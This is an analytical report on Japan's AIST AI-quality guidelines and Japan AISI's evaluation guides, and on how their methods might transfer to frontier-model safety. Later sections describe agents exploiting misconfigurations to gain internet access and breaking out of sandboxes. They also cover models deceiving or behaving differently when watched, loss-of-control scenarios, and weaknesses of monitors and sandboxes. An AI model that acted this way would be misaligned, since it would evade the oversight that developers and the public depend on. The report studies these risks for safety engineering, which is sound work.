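NEDO's list of contractors names AIST, Citadel AI and Corpy but gives no amounts. The May 2026 announcement adds the University of the Ryukyus and NEDO itself, for a total of five organisations. NEDO let contractors subcontract part of the work, so the university probably joined that way. AIST's project page, *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*, names Yutaka Oiwa as the leader.

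AIST's long-standing committee on machine learning quality wrote the Multimodal AI Guideline, and its member lists include nobody from Citadel AI, Corpy or the university. Citadel AI wrote the practical guide, which drew on interviews with more than 20 companies, according to Washinmura's *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026). It is less clear what Corpy and the university did. They may have worked on the trials in healthcare and daily life, since those are the remaining work to account for.

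NEDO expected to sign the contracts in June 2025 and told bidders that the safety criteria had to exist by March 2026, about nine months later. It left BRIDGE's own committee to evaluate the project, after METI's programme director and NEDO have each checked their own work.

### What the Multimodal AI Guideline covers

A multimodal system handles more than one kind of data, which under AIST's definition would include sound and video. The Multimodal AI Guideline mainly concerns systems that take in text and still images and produce text. These may use a single model that reads both, or combine an image model with a language model. For sound, AIST offers only general principles. One example mentions video, but AIST offers no specific method for it either.

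AIST also leaves out agents, meaning systems that repeat steps on their own initiative or change something in the outside world. In the systems it covers, the input passes through the model once, a filter checks the output, and the user sees the result. The software may look something up or do a calculation during this process.

Security is the most serious omission. In a footnote, AIST regrets that it could not cover attacks on multimodal systems, although researchers have reported many, and leaves them to the next edition. The guideline still lists AI security as an external quality, so a company has to set a security goal without any advice on attacks such as hidden instructions in a picture.

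AIST returned to the original Guideline's five external qualities instead of adding to the ten characteristics in its Generative AI Guideline. A company that follows both newer documents has to reconcile the two lists itself. The new element is cross-modal reference ability, AIST's term for matching the things in a picture with the words about them.

### Four levels of matching

AIST's main concern is that people find it hard to agree on the right answer. An estate agent wants a description of a kitchen photograph to mention the size and the window, while an insurer wants it to mention the scorch mark above the cooker. Unless the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a good description, they cannot write requirements or decide whether a system has passed.

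AIST therefore starts by separating content that both pictures and text can express from content that naturally suits only one of them. Both can express which objects are present and their number, colours and positions. Developers use only this shared content to test whether pictures and words match. A photograph of a shirt does not show where the cotton came from, and a text cannot easily convey a fine texture. AIST wants developers to assess such content separately, because otherwise a system would fail for missing information that the picture cannot show.

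For the shared content, AIST defines four levels:

| Level | What the system has to get right | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which things are present, and of what kind | Calling a bicycle a car |
| 2 | Which property belongs to which thing | Describing a red house when the picture has a red car and a white house |
| 3 | How things relate to each other | Putting a desk on the wrong side of a man |
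| 4 | What the scene means | Taking a festival for a riot |

Developers choose the levels that the task needs, mostly from 1 to 3. AIST reserves Level 4 for tasks that require abstract judgement, and advises developers to break such judgements into concrete findings where possible. For the crowd, they could ask whether people are fighting or windows are broken, since testers will agree on those answers more often than on whether it is a "riot".

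Unlike the AISL, which is a safety scale, these levels describe only the kind of matching a task requires. A camera that only has to notice a person near a machine works at Level 1, even though someone could lose a hand if it makes a mistake. A program that captions holiday pictures may need Level 3, although its mistakes hurt nobody. The guideline has no table that connects the two scales. It also gives no error rates, so two systems described by their makers as meeting Level 2 could differ widely in how often they confuse colours.

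Even the concrete levels can be disputed. If the man in the picture faces the camera, the desk on his right is on the viewer's left. AIST wants the test data to specify the type and direction of each relation, which should force a team to settle such questions before it counts mistakes.

### Three ways to build the model

How much developers can repair depends on how the model connects pictures and words. AIST distinguishes three designs and notes that the definitions are its own.

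In a modular design, one model turns the picture into numbers, a small connecting layer translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. Developers normally leave the two large models unchanged and train only the connecting layer. They can improve this layer step by step, but even a small change to it can affect which colour the system assigns to which object. In a native design, a single model processes pictures and text together from the start. It may capture deeper connections, but correcting a fault can mean retraining the whole model, which a company that bought the model cannot do. In a hybrid design, developers train a connecting layer together with some of the larger parts.

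AIST recommends testing in two stages. The first quickly checks how well the model's internal representations of pictures and texts line up. Developers give the model a picture and see whether the matching text is among the closest K texts, then do the same from text to picture. If the right text is among the closest five for 180 of 200 pictures, the score, called recall at 5, is 90 per cent. A model that does badly here will probably fail the second stage, so developers can stop early. The second stage tests the matching itself at the chosen levels, and only this stage decides whether the system passes.

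A company that uses a closed model through an online service may be unable to run the first stage, because it cannot see the model's internal representations. It then depends on the second stage and on the software around the model. For pictures, that software also has to check image quality, and it sends uncertain cases to a person.

### From a risk to a pass rule

The guideline's appendix describes three hypothetical applications. The social network example shows most fully how AIST expects a team to derive a test from a risk. Its system searches posts for possible violations, and people make the final decisions on doubtful ones.

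A post can break the rules through its combination of picture and words. AIST's example is a photograph of a cinema with a question about how to record video. Neither is suspicious alone, but together they suggest that someone wants to film the screen. Wrongly flagging acceptable posts is also a problem, since a violent photograph may be part of a news report and a picture of an operation part of a medical course.

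The team then builds three sets of test posts. In the first, the picture or the text alone is enough to decide. In the second, the system has to combine them. In the third, the context makes an apparently forbidden post acceptable. AIST also recommends pairs of posts with the same picture and different captions, one allowed and one not. A system that ignores the caption gives both posts the same answer, so it scores 50 per cent however good it is at recognising pictures.

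For each category of violation, the team measures the share of flagged posts that break the rules and the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. It also counts mismatches between picture and text and acceptable posts that the system rightly left alone, and measures the time that reviewers save. To pass, the system must miss no more than a set share of rule-breaking posts in the most dangerous categories. AIST lets the company choose that limit. Before launch, the company runs the system on a realistic volume of posts without acting on its suggestions, and compares the suggestions with its staff's decisions.

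The scores should include the reviewers' time. Suppose one post in a thousand breaks the rules, and the network receives a million posts a day. A system that catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts would send the reviewers 950 violations and 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flagged post in eleven would be a violation.

The example also shows a weakness in the levels. AIST defines them as a measure of how well picture and text match, and explicitly leaves out mistakes that involve only one of the two. Yet in the example it applies Levels 1 and 2 to posts that a reviewer can judge from the picture alone. It assigns Levels 2 and 3 to posts like the one about the cinema, although recognising what the user intends seems to belong to Level 4. If AIST itself applies the levels loosely, a client and a supplier will probably need to agree on what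 they mean before writing them into a contract.

### A shop's descriptions and a bridge inspection

In the second application, an online shop has the system draft product descriptions from photographs, and staff correct the drafts before publication. Levels 1 and 2 are enough. The system first lists what is visible, such as a blue shirt with short sleeves, and then writes a short text from that list. It leaves out what the product is made of, which staff add.

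Developers measure how often the category, colour and shape are right, and what share of the sentences is supported by the picture. A draft that says only "This is a blue shirt" could get full marks on the second measure. AIST also measures how long staff take to edit each draft, which should reveal drafts that say too little. After publication, the shop compares the descriptions with customers' returns and complaints. This is the most useful step in the example because it tests the product against what happens to the people who rely on it.

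The third application helps inspectors of bridges and tunnels, and the required level depends on who uses it. A new inspector needs the system to point out and name visible damage, which takes Levels 1 and 2. A senior engineer wants to know what several weak signs mean together and which repair is most urgent, which takes Levels 2 and 3 and sometimes Level 4. AIST warns that a team that has not decided who will use the system may build something too complicated for the site or too weak to support the user's decisions. The measures include the time an inspection takes and whether different inspectors agree more often.

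### After delivery

AIST wants a company to approve the system after a trial on real data, after a limited release, and again before full release. Once the system is in service, the company counts mistakes separately for each level and watches for changes in the pictures, such as new lighting, lower resolution or stronger compression. If performance drops below a set limit, a new evaluation should start automatically.

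The records must let someone repeat the calculation later. They include the inputs, outputs, filter decisions, prompt and model versions, and any human intervention. The company also saves the documents the system consulted as they were at the time, because an old answer could not be explained if a source web page had since changed.

One addition fills the Generative AI Guideline's gap on unannounced model changes. AIST now advises companies to sign contracts that require the provider to announce new versions and replacements and that specify who assesses their effects. The contract should also cover updated information about the model, repeated evaluations, and joint investigation of serious incidents. A large manufacturer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small shop that accepts a provider's standard terms online usually cannot, so it still has to run its own regular tests.

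### The evaluation protocols and the missing results

The protocols that the partners announced in May 2026 belong to the second research item. For this item, NEDO had specified that the researchers should write scenarios of risky situations and behaviour, assemble test data for them, and build a test environment that imitates a real place of use. They were also to set privacy criteria and trial the introduction of AI at one or more real sites.

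The trials on at least five products could provide better evidence than AIST's invented examples. NEDO told bidders at the briefing that they could use products already on sale and did not have to use their own. Washinmura's summary describes the protocols only in general terms, by field of use and stage of development. Readers would need the test items, pass marks and the products' scores to judge how strict the protocols are or to compare products.

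The Multimodal AI Guideline contains no test results for any model and no numerical pass marks. Its three applications are fictitious, so nobody has measured whether the shop's staff would save time or the inspectors would overlook less damage. Citadel AI's interviews are closer to practice and can show what companies do and where they struggle, but they do not establish that a company's safeguards work.

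In one year, the project could have applied the four levels to a commercial model, with two teams setting the levels independently and each testing the model. That would have shown whether the levels help people agree, which is why AIST introduced them. A year was hardly enough time to build a long record from products in service.

### Work on agents

AIST has also begun work on agents, which the Multimodal AI Guideline excludes. An agent carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step itself and often operating other software. Testing single answers is not enough, because mistakes accumulate over the steps. If an agent does each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only about 82 per cent of the time.

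In slides dated 22 July 2025, Oiwa announced a workshop on the subject, to be held in Ito on 1 and 2 August. The participants were to define example systems, list their problems, discuss countermeasures and write up the results, in order to find an outline for AIST's next guideline. Everyone had to be working on the quality of agents already and bring a one-page position paper. The programme left about eight and a half hours for the joint work, which was enough time to produce an outline but hardly enough to write requirements.

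The workshop was part of a wider change of approach that Oiwa had proposed earlier that month. He argued that quality engineers used to have time to catch up with a technology. Conventional software took about ten years to go from its first clear form to large-scale problems, and machine learning took six or seven, which was only just enough. The committee kept rewriting its text on generative AI as the technology changed, and he felt they had chased it desperately. He expected engineers would certainly be too late for later kinds of AI.

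Oiwa therefore wanted AIST to work out which risks might appear in the next five to seven years, schedule guidelines for them, and have provisional countermeasures ready when the technology arrived. He conceded that guidelines based on forecasts would be imperfect and would need revision once real problems appeared. The approach seems sensible for a voluntary document, since a company can ignore advice about a risk that never appears. A premature requirement is a greater burden if a client writes it into a contract.

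AIST had already lost its head start on agents. The condition for joining the workshop shows that companies were building or checking agents before AIST had an outline. The guideline AIST published eight months later covered pictures and text. The May 2026 announcement also concentrated on multimodal and generative AI, according to Washinmura's *AI Safety Foundation Established to Support Safe Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). That month Oiwa still listed agents among the areas AI was spreading into, and AIST was planning another summer workshop for fiscal 2026.

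Until AIST publishes a text on agents, its most relevant advice is in the Generative AI Guideline, which recommends checking each call to an outside service. This can stop a single forbidden action, but it does little against a series of permitted actions that together do harm, such as many small refunds to the same person, unless the developers have anticipated that pattern and the software keeps count.

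Robots raise a similar problem because they act repeatedly and change their surroundings, two features that AIST excluded from the Multimodal AI Guideline. In January 2026, METI planned a further BRIDGE project to establish methods for evaluating AI safety in robotics and similar fields, and to strengthen Japan AISI.

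## Has this work influenced safety research on frontier models?

Frontier models are the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The strongest evidence that AIST's work has influenced research on their safety is documented use, where someone cites the work or takes something from it. Engineers who work on both kinds of research are weaker evidence, because they probably exchange ideas but may not. Resemblance is the weakest, since two groups often write similar things after reading the same international standards.

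### Japan AISI and AIST's part in it

Japan AISI is the most likely route for this work to influence safety research on frontier models. The government founded it on 14 February 2024, after Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit the previous November. Its tasks are to study safety standards and checking tools, develop ways to evaluate AI, and cooperate with similar institutes abroad. The contents of its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), list work on international standards and conformity assessment alongside evaluation methods, cooperation abroad and sharing results with industry.

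In April 2025, twelve ministries and agencies and five other public bodies took part, according to Seo. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) houses the secretariat. AIST and three other research institutions, including the National Institute of Informatics, provide technical support.

Three of the five bodies, AIST, the National Institute of Informatics and the IPA, contributed to the Guideline. Some of the same people have worked on the Guideline and with Japan AISI, including Oiwa, who led the project and later became responsible for AIST's partnership with Japan AISI. Japan AISI presented its first two guides at AIST's symposium on AI quality in November 2024.

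Japan AISI (2026) defines AI safety broadly, including conventional safety and security along with fairness, privacy and transparency, so cooperation with AIST comes naturally. This definition covers both a chatbot that treats men and women differently and a model that helps someone build a weapon. Most of AIST's work addresses the first kind of problem, so its close contact with Japan AISI does not show that AIST has influenced work on the second.

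### A single definition in the evaluation guide

Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is for companies that develop or provide AI systems, mainly those built on large language models. Japan AISI published it in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025 to cover models that also handle images. The guide sets out ten perspectives: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. For each, it describes possible risks and gives sample questions for evaluators.

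Japan AISI cites the Guideline's fourth edition only for its definition of a large language model, which is simply a neural language model trained in advance on a large body of text. This is a documented but very small use of the Guideline, and an odd one, because the Guideline's method does not suit these models.

Japan AISI drew the structure of its evaluation guide from other sources. It took six key elements of AI safety from the ministries' AI Guidelines for Business, then chose the ten perspectives from Japanese, American, British and Singaporean publications. Those publications include the interim report by Bengio and colleagues, from which AIST also took the list of risks in its Generative AI Guideline.

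Any indirect influence AIST's guideline had through the AI Guidelines for Business was small. Seo claims that most of the concrete advice in the latter cites AIST's guideline. Even if he is right, Japan AISI mainly took the ministries' definitions and general principles from the AI Guidelines for Business.

Some of Japan AISI's sample questions do resemble points in the Guideline:

| What Japan AISI wants evaluators to check | Closest point in the Guideline |
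|---|---|
| Questions with the same meaning get consistent answers | Stability (C-2) |
| The data are accurate, uncorrupted and properly labelled | Adequacy of data (B-3) |
| There are enough good training data for practical use | Coverage (B-1) |
| The data are not biased by race, gender or similar attributes | Fairness adjustments to the data (B-4) |
| Logs show how the system worked | Monitoring and records (E-0) |
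| The system withholds information useful for terrorism | None |
| Users can tell that a machine wrote the text | None |

The matches are loose, and any careful engineer might have written the first five checks. The Guideline's most distinctive feature, its graded levels, is absent. For example, Japan AISI recommends checking that there are no problems with a system's toxicity score, but leaves the evaluator to decide what score would be a problem.

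The part of Japan AISI's evaluation guide closest to frontier safety is also where AIST has the least to offer. Japan AISI wants evaluators to test whether a system withholds information that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AIST's Generative AI Guideline excludes both deliberate misuse and quality management of the underlying model.

### Red teaming, tools and agents

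Japan AISI's guide to red teaming also dates from September 2024. In March 2025, it added a worked example in which testers attacked a system that answers from retrieved documents, along with the testers' paperwork. Japan AISI's short description of the guide does not mention AIST, but a description that short would be unlikely to list sources.

Japan AISI has also released aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluation. In explaining why it built the tool, Japan AISI refers to its own two guides and to companies' need for tools and test data. It does not mention Qunomon, AIST's older test bed. The two programs have a similar purpose, but that alone does not show that Qunomon influenced aisev.

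A healthcare working group adapted the evaluation guide for medical services by sorting its checks into five phases of a system's life. Part of the text is available in a format that companies can load into an AI service. A medical company that follows the adapted guide will work through Japan AISI's perspectives without needing an AISL.

In July 2026, Japan AISI revised the main guide again because AI agents had become more common. According to its summary of the new version, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), its researchers extracted more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and sorted them by impact and by the part of an agent system where each arises. They added questions to eight of the ten perspectives and created a new perspective, observation and control, that applies only to agents.

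The new perspective has two parts. The first concerns an agent that departs from its goals. Evaluators check whether the company can observe and stop actions it has classed as high-risk, such as deleting files or gaining extra access rights. The second concerns the agent's effects on its surroundings, including harmful requests to outside services, information leaks, problems between agents, and injuries when an agent operates physical equipment.

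These checks are closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers than anything in AIST's published guidelines, which do not yet cover agents. The summary lists the AI Guidelines for Business and five foreign publications as sources. It also lists five evaluation tools, including one from Citadel AI, AIST's partner in the NEDO safety project. Neither list includes the Guideline or Qunomon. This omission is weak evidence against AIST's influence, because a summary names only the main sources and the full March 2025 version did cite the Guideline.

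Japan AISI added nothing for agents under data quality or verifiability because its researchers found no relevant risks in the documents. Data quality is AIST's strongest subject, so this suggests that the method has little in common with the newest safety questions. It may also reflect the literature, since people who write about agents tend to start from a model someone else has trained, and the Guideline's requirements apply mostly before training is complete.

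### The Data Quality Management Guidebook

The clearest documented use is in Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026). Japan AISI's standards team wrote it with data experts from the IPA, publishing a draft in February 2025 and the first full version that March. Version 1.02, of May 2026, lists the fourth edition of the Guideline in its references and describes it in an appendix.

The appendix summarises the three layers of quality, explains that data quality is part of internal quality, and reproduces AIST's diagrams of the layers. The official text is in English, so foreign readers can read an outline of an edition that AIST has not yet published in English.

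The guidebook's framework does not depend on the appendix. Japan AISI and the IPA consider three aspects of data: the activities that produce them, the organisation that manages those activities, and the state of the data. To describe the state of the data, they use 24 characteristics from the international standards ISO/IEC 25012 and ISO/IEC 5259-2. Three of these, representativeness, balance and diversity, cover much of what AIST calls coverage and uniformity, but their names and definitions come from the standards.

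The practical advice also differs. The guidebook advises readers to check during planning whether they have defined a required quality level for each set of data. They could take that level from AIST's tables, so the two documents could be used together. But the main framework has no step for getting from a possible injury to an AISL and then to a coverage criterion. Japan AISI and the IPA advise readers to balance quality against cost and accept that errors will occur. Seo's standard of "enough" is similar, though any quality engineer might hold the same view.

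A developer of frontier models would find the appendix useful mainly as a pointer to AIST. Japan AISI and the IPA wrote the guidebook for organisations in general, from executives to auditors, and deliberately cover ordinary and generative AI together. They discuss how to keep data accurate, traceable and lawful, but not how the choice of training data could keep a very capable model from acquiring dangerous abilities.

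### Traces abroad

AIST's clearest contribution to an international text is still ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety, not frontier models. In their 2025 slides, neither Oiwa nor Seo names a frontier developer or foreign safety institute that has adopted the Guideline. Both had good reason to mention one if they knew of one, but they may not know who has read their work.

A citation in a foreign document would be better evidence. The most likely places to find one are the joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, the British institute's research agenda, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether any of these refers to AIST. AIST's methods could reach the network through Japan AISI, which works with the other institutes and with Oiwa, but none is known to have done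 so.

Ideas have clearly moved in the other direction. Oiwa, for example, used the British research agenda of May 2025 as his benchmark for the whole field. He considered it the strongest document of its kind, but thought that even its writers had not yet worked out the direction of research based on risk.

Seo's slides give a more technical example, a method for detecting deception from a language model's internal state, from a 2025 paper by Kai Wang and colleagues. The researchers gave a model questions with two possible answers, once normally and once with an instruction to lie. They recorded the numbers inside the model each time and calculated the differences between the two cases. The direction in which these differences varied most served as a marker of deception for checking new answers.

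Seo called this a "lie detector" and thought it might also reveal when a model flatters users or shifts the blame for its mistakes. He considered those habits side effects of the training that makes models behave acceptably. The method is limited because a model that lies on instruction may differ internally from one that misleads people without being told to. Still, the founder of a project on industrial quality was now presenting research on whether a model is honest, a central question in frontier safety.

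### Why Oiwa expects to be late

AIST's own view of advanced AI comes mainly from the two talks of July 2025, in which Oiwa argued that quality engineers would be too late for coming kinds of AI because the technology was so powerful and developing so fast. In his view, engineers had not caught up even with GPT-type models, and for more advanced AI they could do little more than extend existing methods. He added that these technologies could cause trouble as soon as a company released them. The coming technologies he listed ranged from multimodal models and agents to artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

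On 8 July, Oiwa said that the AIST team had still managed to make something useful on generative AI. On 22 July, he added to the same timeline that they had tried hard but were not in time at all. He found it frightening that AIST was not behind the rest of the world. He said everyone was relying on lists such as the OWASP Top 10, a ranking of security weaknesses. He compared it to a list of the year's top ten news stories, chosen more for topicality than completeness. Japan AISI's evaluation guide refers to the same list.

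The dates support him. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AIST began work on generative AI in 2023, and its generative AI guideline appeared in May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT. To publish by ChatGPT's release, a team that needs two years would have had to start in late 2020, a few months after the Guideline's first edition. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was already available to some developers, so a forecaster would have had some evidence to work from, but few people at the time expected a chatbot with a mass audience.

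Oiwa proposed drafting guidelines from forecasts. He pictured overlapping cycles of forecast, first guideline and revision, one for each technology. Seo made a similar case with cars. Societies learned to live with cars by responding to accidents over a century, he said, but generative AI is like Ferraris, large lorries and flying cars all arriving at once. He warned that only reacting to accidents could lead to a series of disaster-scale incidents.

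A year later, Japan AISI was still doing the kind of catching up that Oiwa wanted to get away from. Its July 2026 revision for agents was based on risks that others had already described, and Japan AISI said it made the revision because agents were spreading. The revision did, however, produce usable questions sooner than AIST's own work on agents.

### Predictions of collapse by 2027 or 2030

Oiwa wanted to return AI safety to "Science/Engineering". He said that by about 2020 engineers had begun to treat AI as a technology they could control, but ChatGPT made it seem uncanny again. He dismissed people who predicted on technical grounds that society could collapse as early as 2027 or 2030, and remarked that for some reason they had job titles such as "Author". He complained that they confused risk with social fear, and forecasts with science fiction.

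He named no one, but a scenario called *AI 2027* fits the description. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with several colleagues in April 2025, three months before the talks. In the scenario, companies use AI to do AI research, so each generation of models helps build the next one faster. The developers then lose the ability to check their models' real goals, while competition discourages them from stopping. In one of the two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone around 2030.

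Researchers can take these risks seriously without believing in those dates. They argue that because developers train models by rewarding answers that look good to a judge, a capable model may learn to look good without being safe, which would make good test results misleading. A valve, by contrast, cannot behave better because it is being inspected. They also argue that a system that plans and acts over many steps can do harm before anyone reviews its output. In their 2024 interim report, Bengio and colleagues recorded broad agreement that the models of the day could not yet escape human control, and disagreement about whether and when later ones might. Japan AISI has decided to add checks on agents that depart from their goals, so a government body now considers a modest version of the problem worth evaluating.

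Oiwa shares more of this reasoning than his tone suggests. He also expects progress to accelerate and safety engineering to fall behind, and he wants people to prepare before there is any harm to study. His own horizon of five to seven years from 2025 ends between 2030 and 2032, so it includes both dates he mocked. He disagrees about which forecasts deserve an engineer's time. His objection has some force, because a prediction of collapse doesn't help a designer much unless it explains which part will fail, how, and what warning signs to look for. But his slides don't explain how to tell such a forecast from science fiction, and the forecaster's job title isn't enough to decide it.

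Oiwa's division of labour raises a further difficulty. Drawing on the British agenda, he separated the risks of "bad people" using AI from the risks of "good people" using it. He thought governments should lead on the first with regulation and worldwide monitoring, while engineers and industry should prevent the second through better technology. A model that escapes the control of a well-meaning developer belongs in the second group, so by his own scheme the problem falls to engineers like him.

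AIST's safety tables leave out how often a harm would occur, which is another reason not to set aside loss-of-control scenarios just because they are unlikely. AIST does let developers exclude conditions that cannot occur, but to exclude a loss of control this way, an engineer would have to show that it is impossible for the system in question.

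## Which of its methods would work for a frontier model?

AIST's guidelines have had little visible influence on frontier safety work, but their methods could still be useful there. The companies that train the most capable models face some of the same questions as the Guideline's committee. They have to decide how much care a use requires, which conditions to test and how far to trust a safeguard.

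### Two scales with almost the same name

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy ties the safeguards on a model to what the model can do. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASL). Three years earlier, AIST had introduced levels with the same English name, abbreviated AISL.

AISL 3 and ASL-3 mean different things. AIST tells developers to redesign a system if its trained model would need AISL 3. ASL-3 is a set of security measures and limits on use that Anthropic has applied to released models since May 2025. Anyone who confuses the scales could conclude that Anthropic sells systems that AIST advises against, or that its models have met a Japanese standard.

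AIST rates how reliable a model must be for a particular use. If its injury table applied to the heater shop's assistant, whose bad advice could seriously injure a customer, the model would need AISL 0.2 with staff checking every answer, or AISL 1 with staff watching and able to step in. Without either safeguard, the shop would need a full IEC 61508 analysis.

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the model itself against capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Roughly, a model reaches High for biology if it could give a novice real help in making a known weapon. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

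| | AISL | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the rating | A trained component in one product | A model, whatever people use it for |
| What raises it | Worse harm, or less chance for people to prevent it | New dangerous abilities |
| What lowers it | Supervision, or conventional software that overrides the model | Nothing in the product; the developer has to add safeguards |
| When people set it | While they design the product | After tests, or from forecasts of the next model |

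A tiny network that opens a valve in a chemical plant could need a high AISL without coming near a capability threshold. A model that could help a novice make a weapon has crossed a capability threshold, even if customers have so far used it only to write emails.

The two approaches also differ on what counts as a failure. The fourth edition defines safety as avoiding harm from the component's undesirable decisions, such as overlooking an object. A model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon has not made a mistake in that sense. A developer could add such instructions to the list of undesirable outputs, but AIST offers no help with this because its Generative AI Guideline excludes deliberate misuse.

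A developer who follows AIST's guidelines tries to show that a model is good enough at its task. But METR, which evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the labs' policies include tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit those capabilities.

Thresholds can also depend on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filings that in November 2026 the company decided it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based the decision on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic had thus rated models that didn't exist yet, much as a developer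 sets an AISL before training a model. This is also close to Oiwa's proposal to prepare guidelines from forecasts.

A rating is useful only if it leads to action. At AISL 3, AIST's response is simple because engineers can usually give the critical function to a conventional part, such as a pressure mat. No conventional part can replace a general-purpose model, so the labs' equivalent is to stop or wait, which costs far more. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a critic's charge that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's promise to stop or wait unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control.

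Neither scale can replace the other, but a lab could combine them. AIST's table has a column for what people can do to prevent harm, and the thresholds have no equivalent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. A table of capability against access would make such judgements easier to compare.

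### Test conditions for an agent

Tests of agents are easier to organise than tests of chatbots because the testers choose the situation. Suppose a lab wants to know whether an agent oversteps its permissions. In the manner of AIST's problem analysis, it could describe its tests by five attributes:

- task: coding, research, data analysis, customer service, office work
- access: the task's own files, shared files, the company network, outside services
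- obstacle: none, a missing permission, a broken tool, an impossible task
- supervision: the agent hears that people are watching, that nobody is, or nothing about it
- length: minutes, hours, days

This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 situations and 143 pairs of values from different attributes. Twenty well-chosen situations cover all the pairs. A lab that had mostly tested short coding tasks would quickly notice that it had never combined a missing permission with a job lasting several days.

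Pair-wise coverage has the same weakness here as in the sales forecast, since it can miss an agent that misbehaves only when three conditions coincide. Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts in the relevant situation for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Testing twenty situations is a sensible way to spread the effort, but one run of each gives very little evidence about rare behaviour.

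The agent can also change the conditions it operates under. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. AIST lets developers exclude conditions as impossible, and a tester might well have excluded internet access. For an agent, each of these exclusions depends on a barrier working, so somebody has to test the barrier.

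The fourth edition's rules for reusing a trained model may be more valuable to labs and their customers than its coverage criteria. A company can rely on the original developer's quality records if two conditions hold:

1. The original developer did equivalent quality work, to at least the level that the new product needs.
2. The new conditions of use all lie within those that the original developer analysed.

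Otherwise, the company has to start a new quality process, which includes examining the old training data. For less demanding uses, it can treat those data as unknown and focus on its own tests. AIST doubts that sample tests alone are enough and advises the company to learn as much as it can about the data.

The second condition would be useful for frontier models. If a lab tested its agent with a person approving every step, its records do not cover a customer who lets the agent work alone overnight. AIST acknowledges that it can be hard to judge whether one set of conditions lies within another, because people take so much about the original use for granted. But an agent's access, running time and supervision are easier to compare than every text a user might enter.

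### Safeguards around the model

AIST expects many products to get their safety from the software around the model, and OpenAI holds a similar view of its own models. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, because it cannot yet fully trust a model to do what its developers intend. It uses several layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

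The Guideline is stricter about what counts as a safeguard, since only conventionally assured software can lower a model's level. A sandbox could qualify because it is conventional software, but a monitor that is itself a language model could not, however well it did in tests. This prevents a lab from using one poorly understood model to vouch for another, though it seems harsh when the monitor catches most misbehaviour.

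AIST's rule doesn't account for the possibility that an agent will look for a way out of its sandbox. A pressure mat only has to detect a person's weight, and doesn't have to resist the camera. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Singh reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A mat that passed its tests will still protect people when the machine gets a newer camera, but a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, so a lab that borrowed AIST's rule would have to renew the credit for each model.

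Functional safety also has a way to calculate how often several layers will all fail. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 escape attempts. If their failures are independent, both miss about 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats both, both miss about 1 in 900. IEC 61508 has a method for estimating such shared failures in hardware, where typical causes are heat or a power cut. It is harder to write a formula for an intelligent agent that tries one barrier after another, but the question of what the layers have in common still applies directly.

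OpenAI has gone further than AIST by setting a reaction time for human supervisors. AIST's injury table gives credit for a supervisor without setting one. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's training guidelines set a deadline for answering urgent alerts, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time. This is fail-safe, since an inattentive supervisor wastes only computing time. AIST could use the same idea for the factory camera.

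The timing of AIST's checks is a problem for frontier models, however. AIST puts its main quality checks between development and service, and wants developers to remain free to explore during the trial phase. This is reasonable for a sales forecast, which can't hurt anyone before the shop uses it, but the incidents at OpenAI happened during testing and training. A lab would have to do AIST's risk analysis before the trial phase, and frontier companies are now discussing such a rule. In December 2026, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.

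### When the builder does not know the right answer

The fourth edition of AIST's guidelines excludes problems for which the builder cannot supply the right answer, such as building a game program stronger than its maker. AIST says these problems need a different approach, starting with how people state what the system should do, and leaves them for later study.

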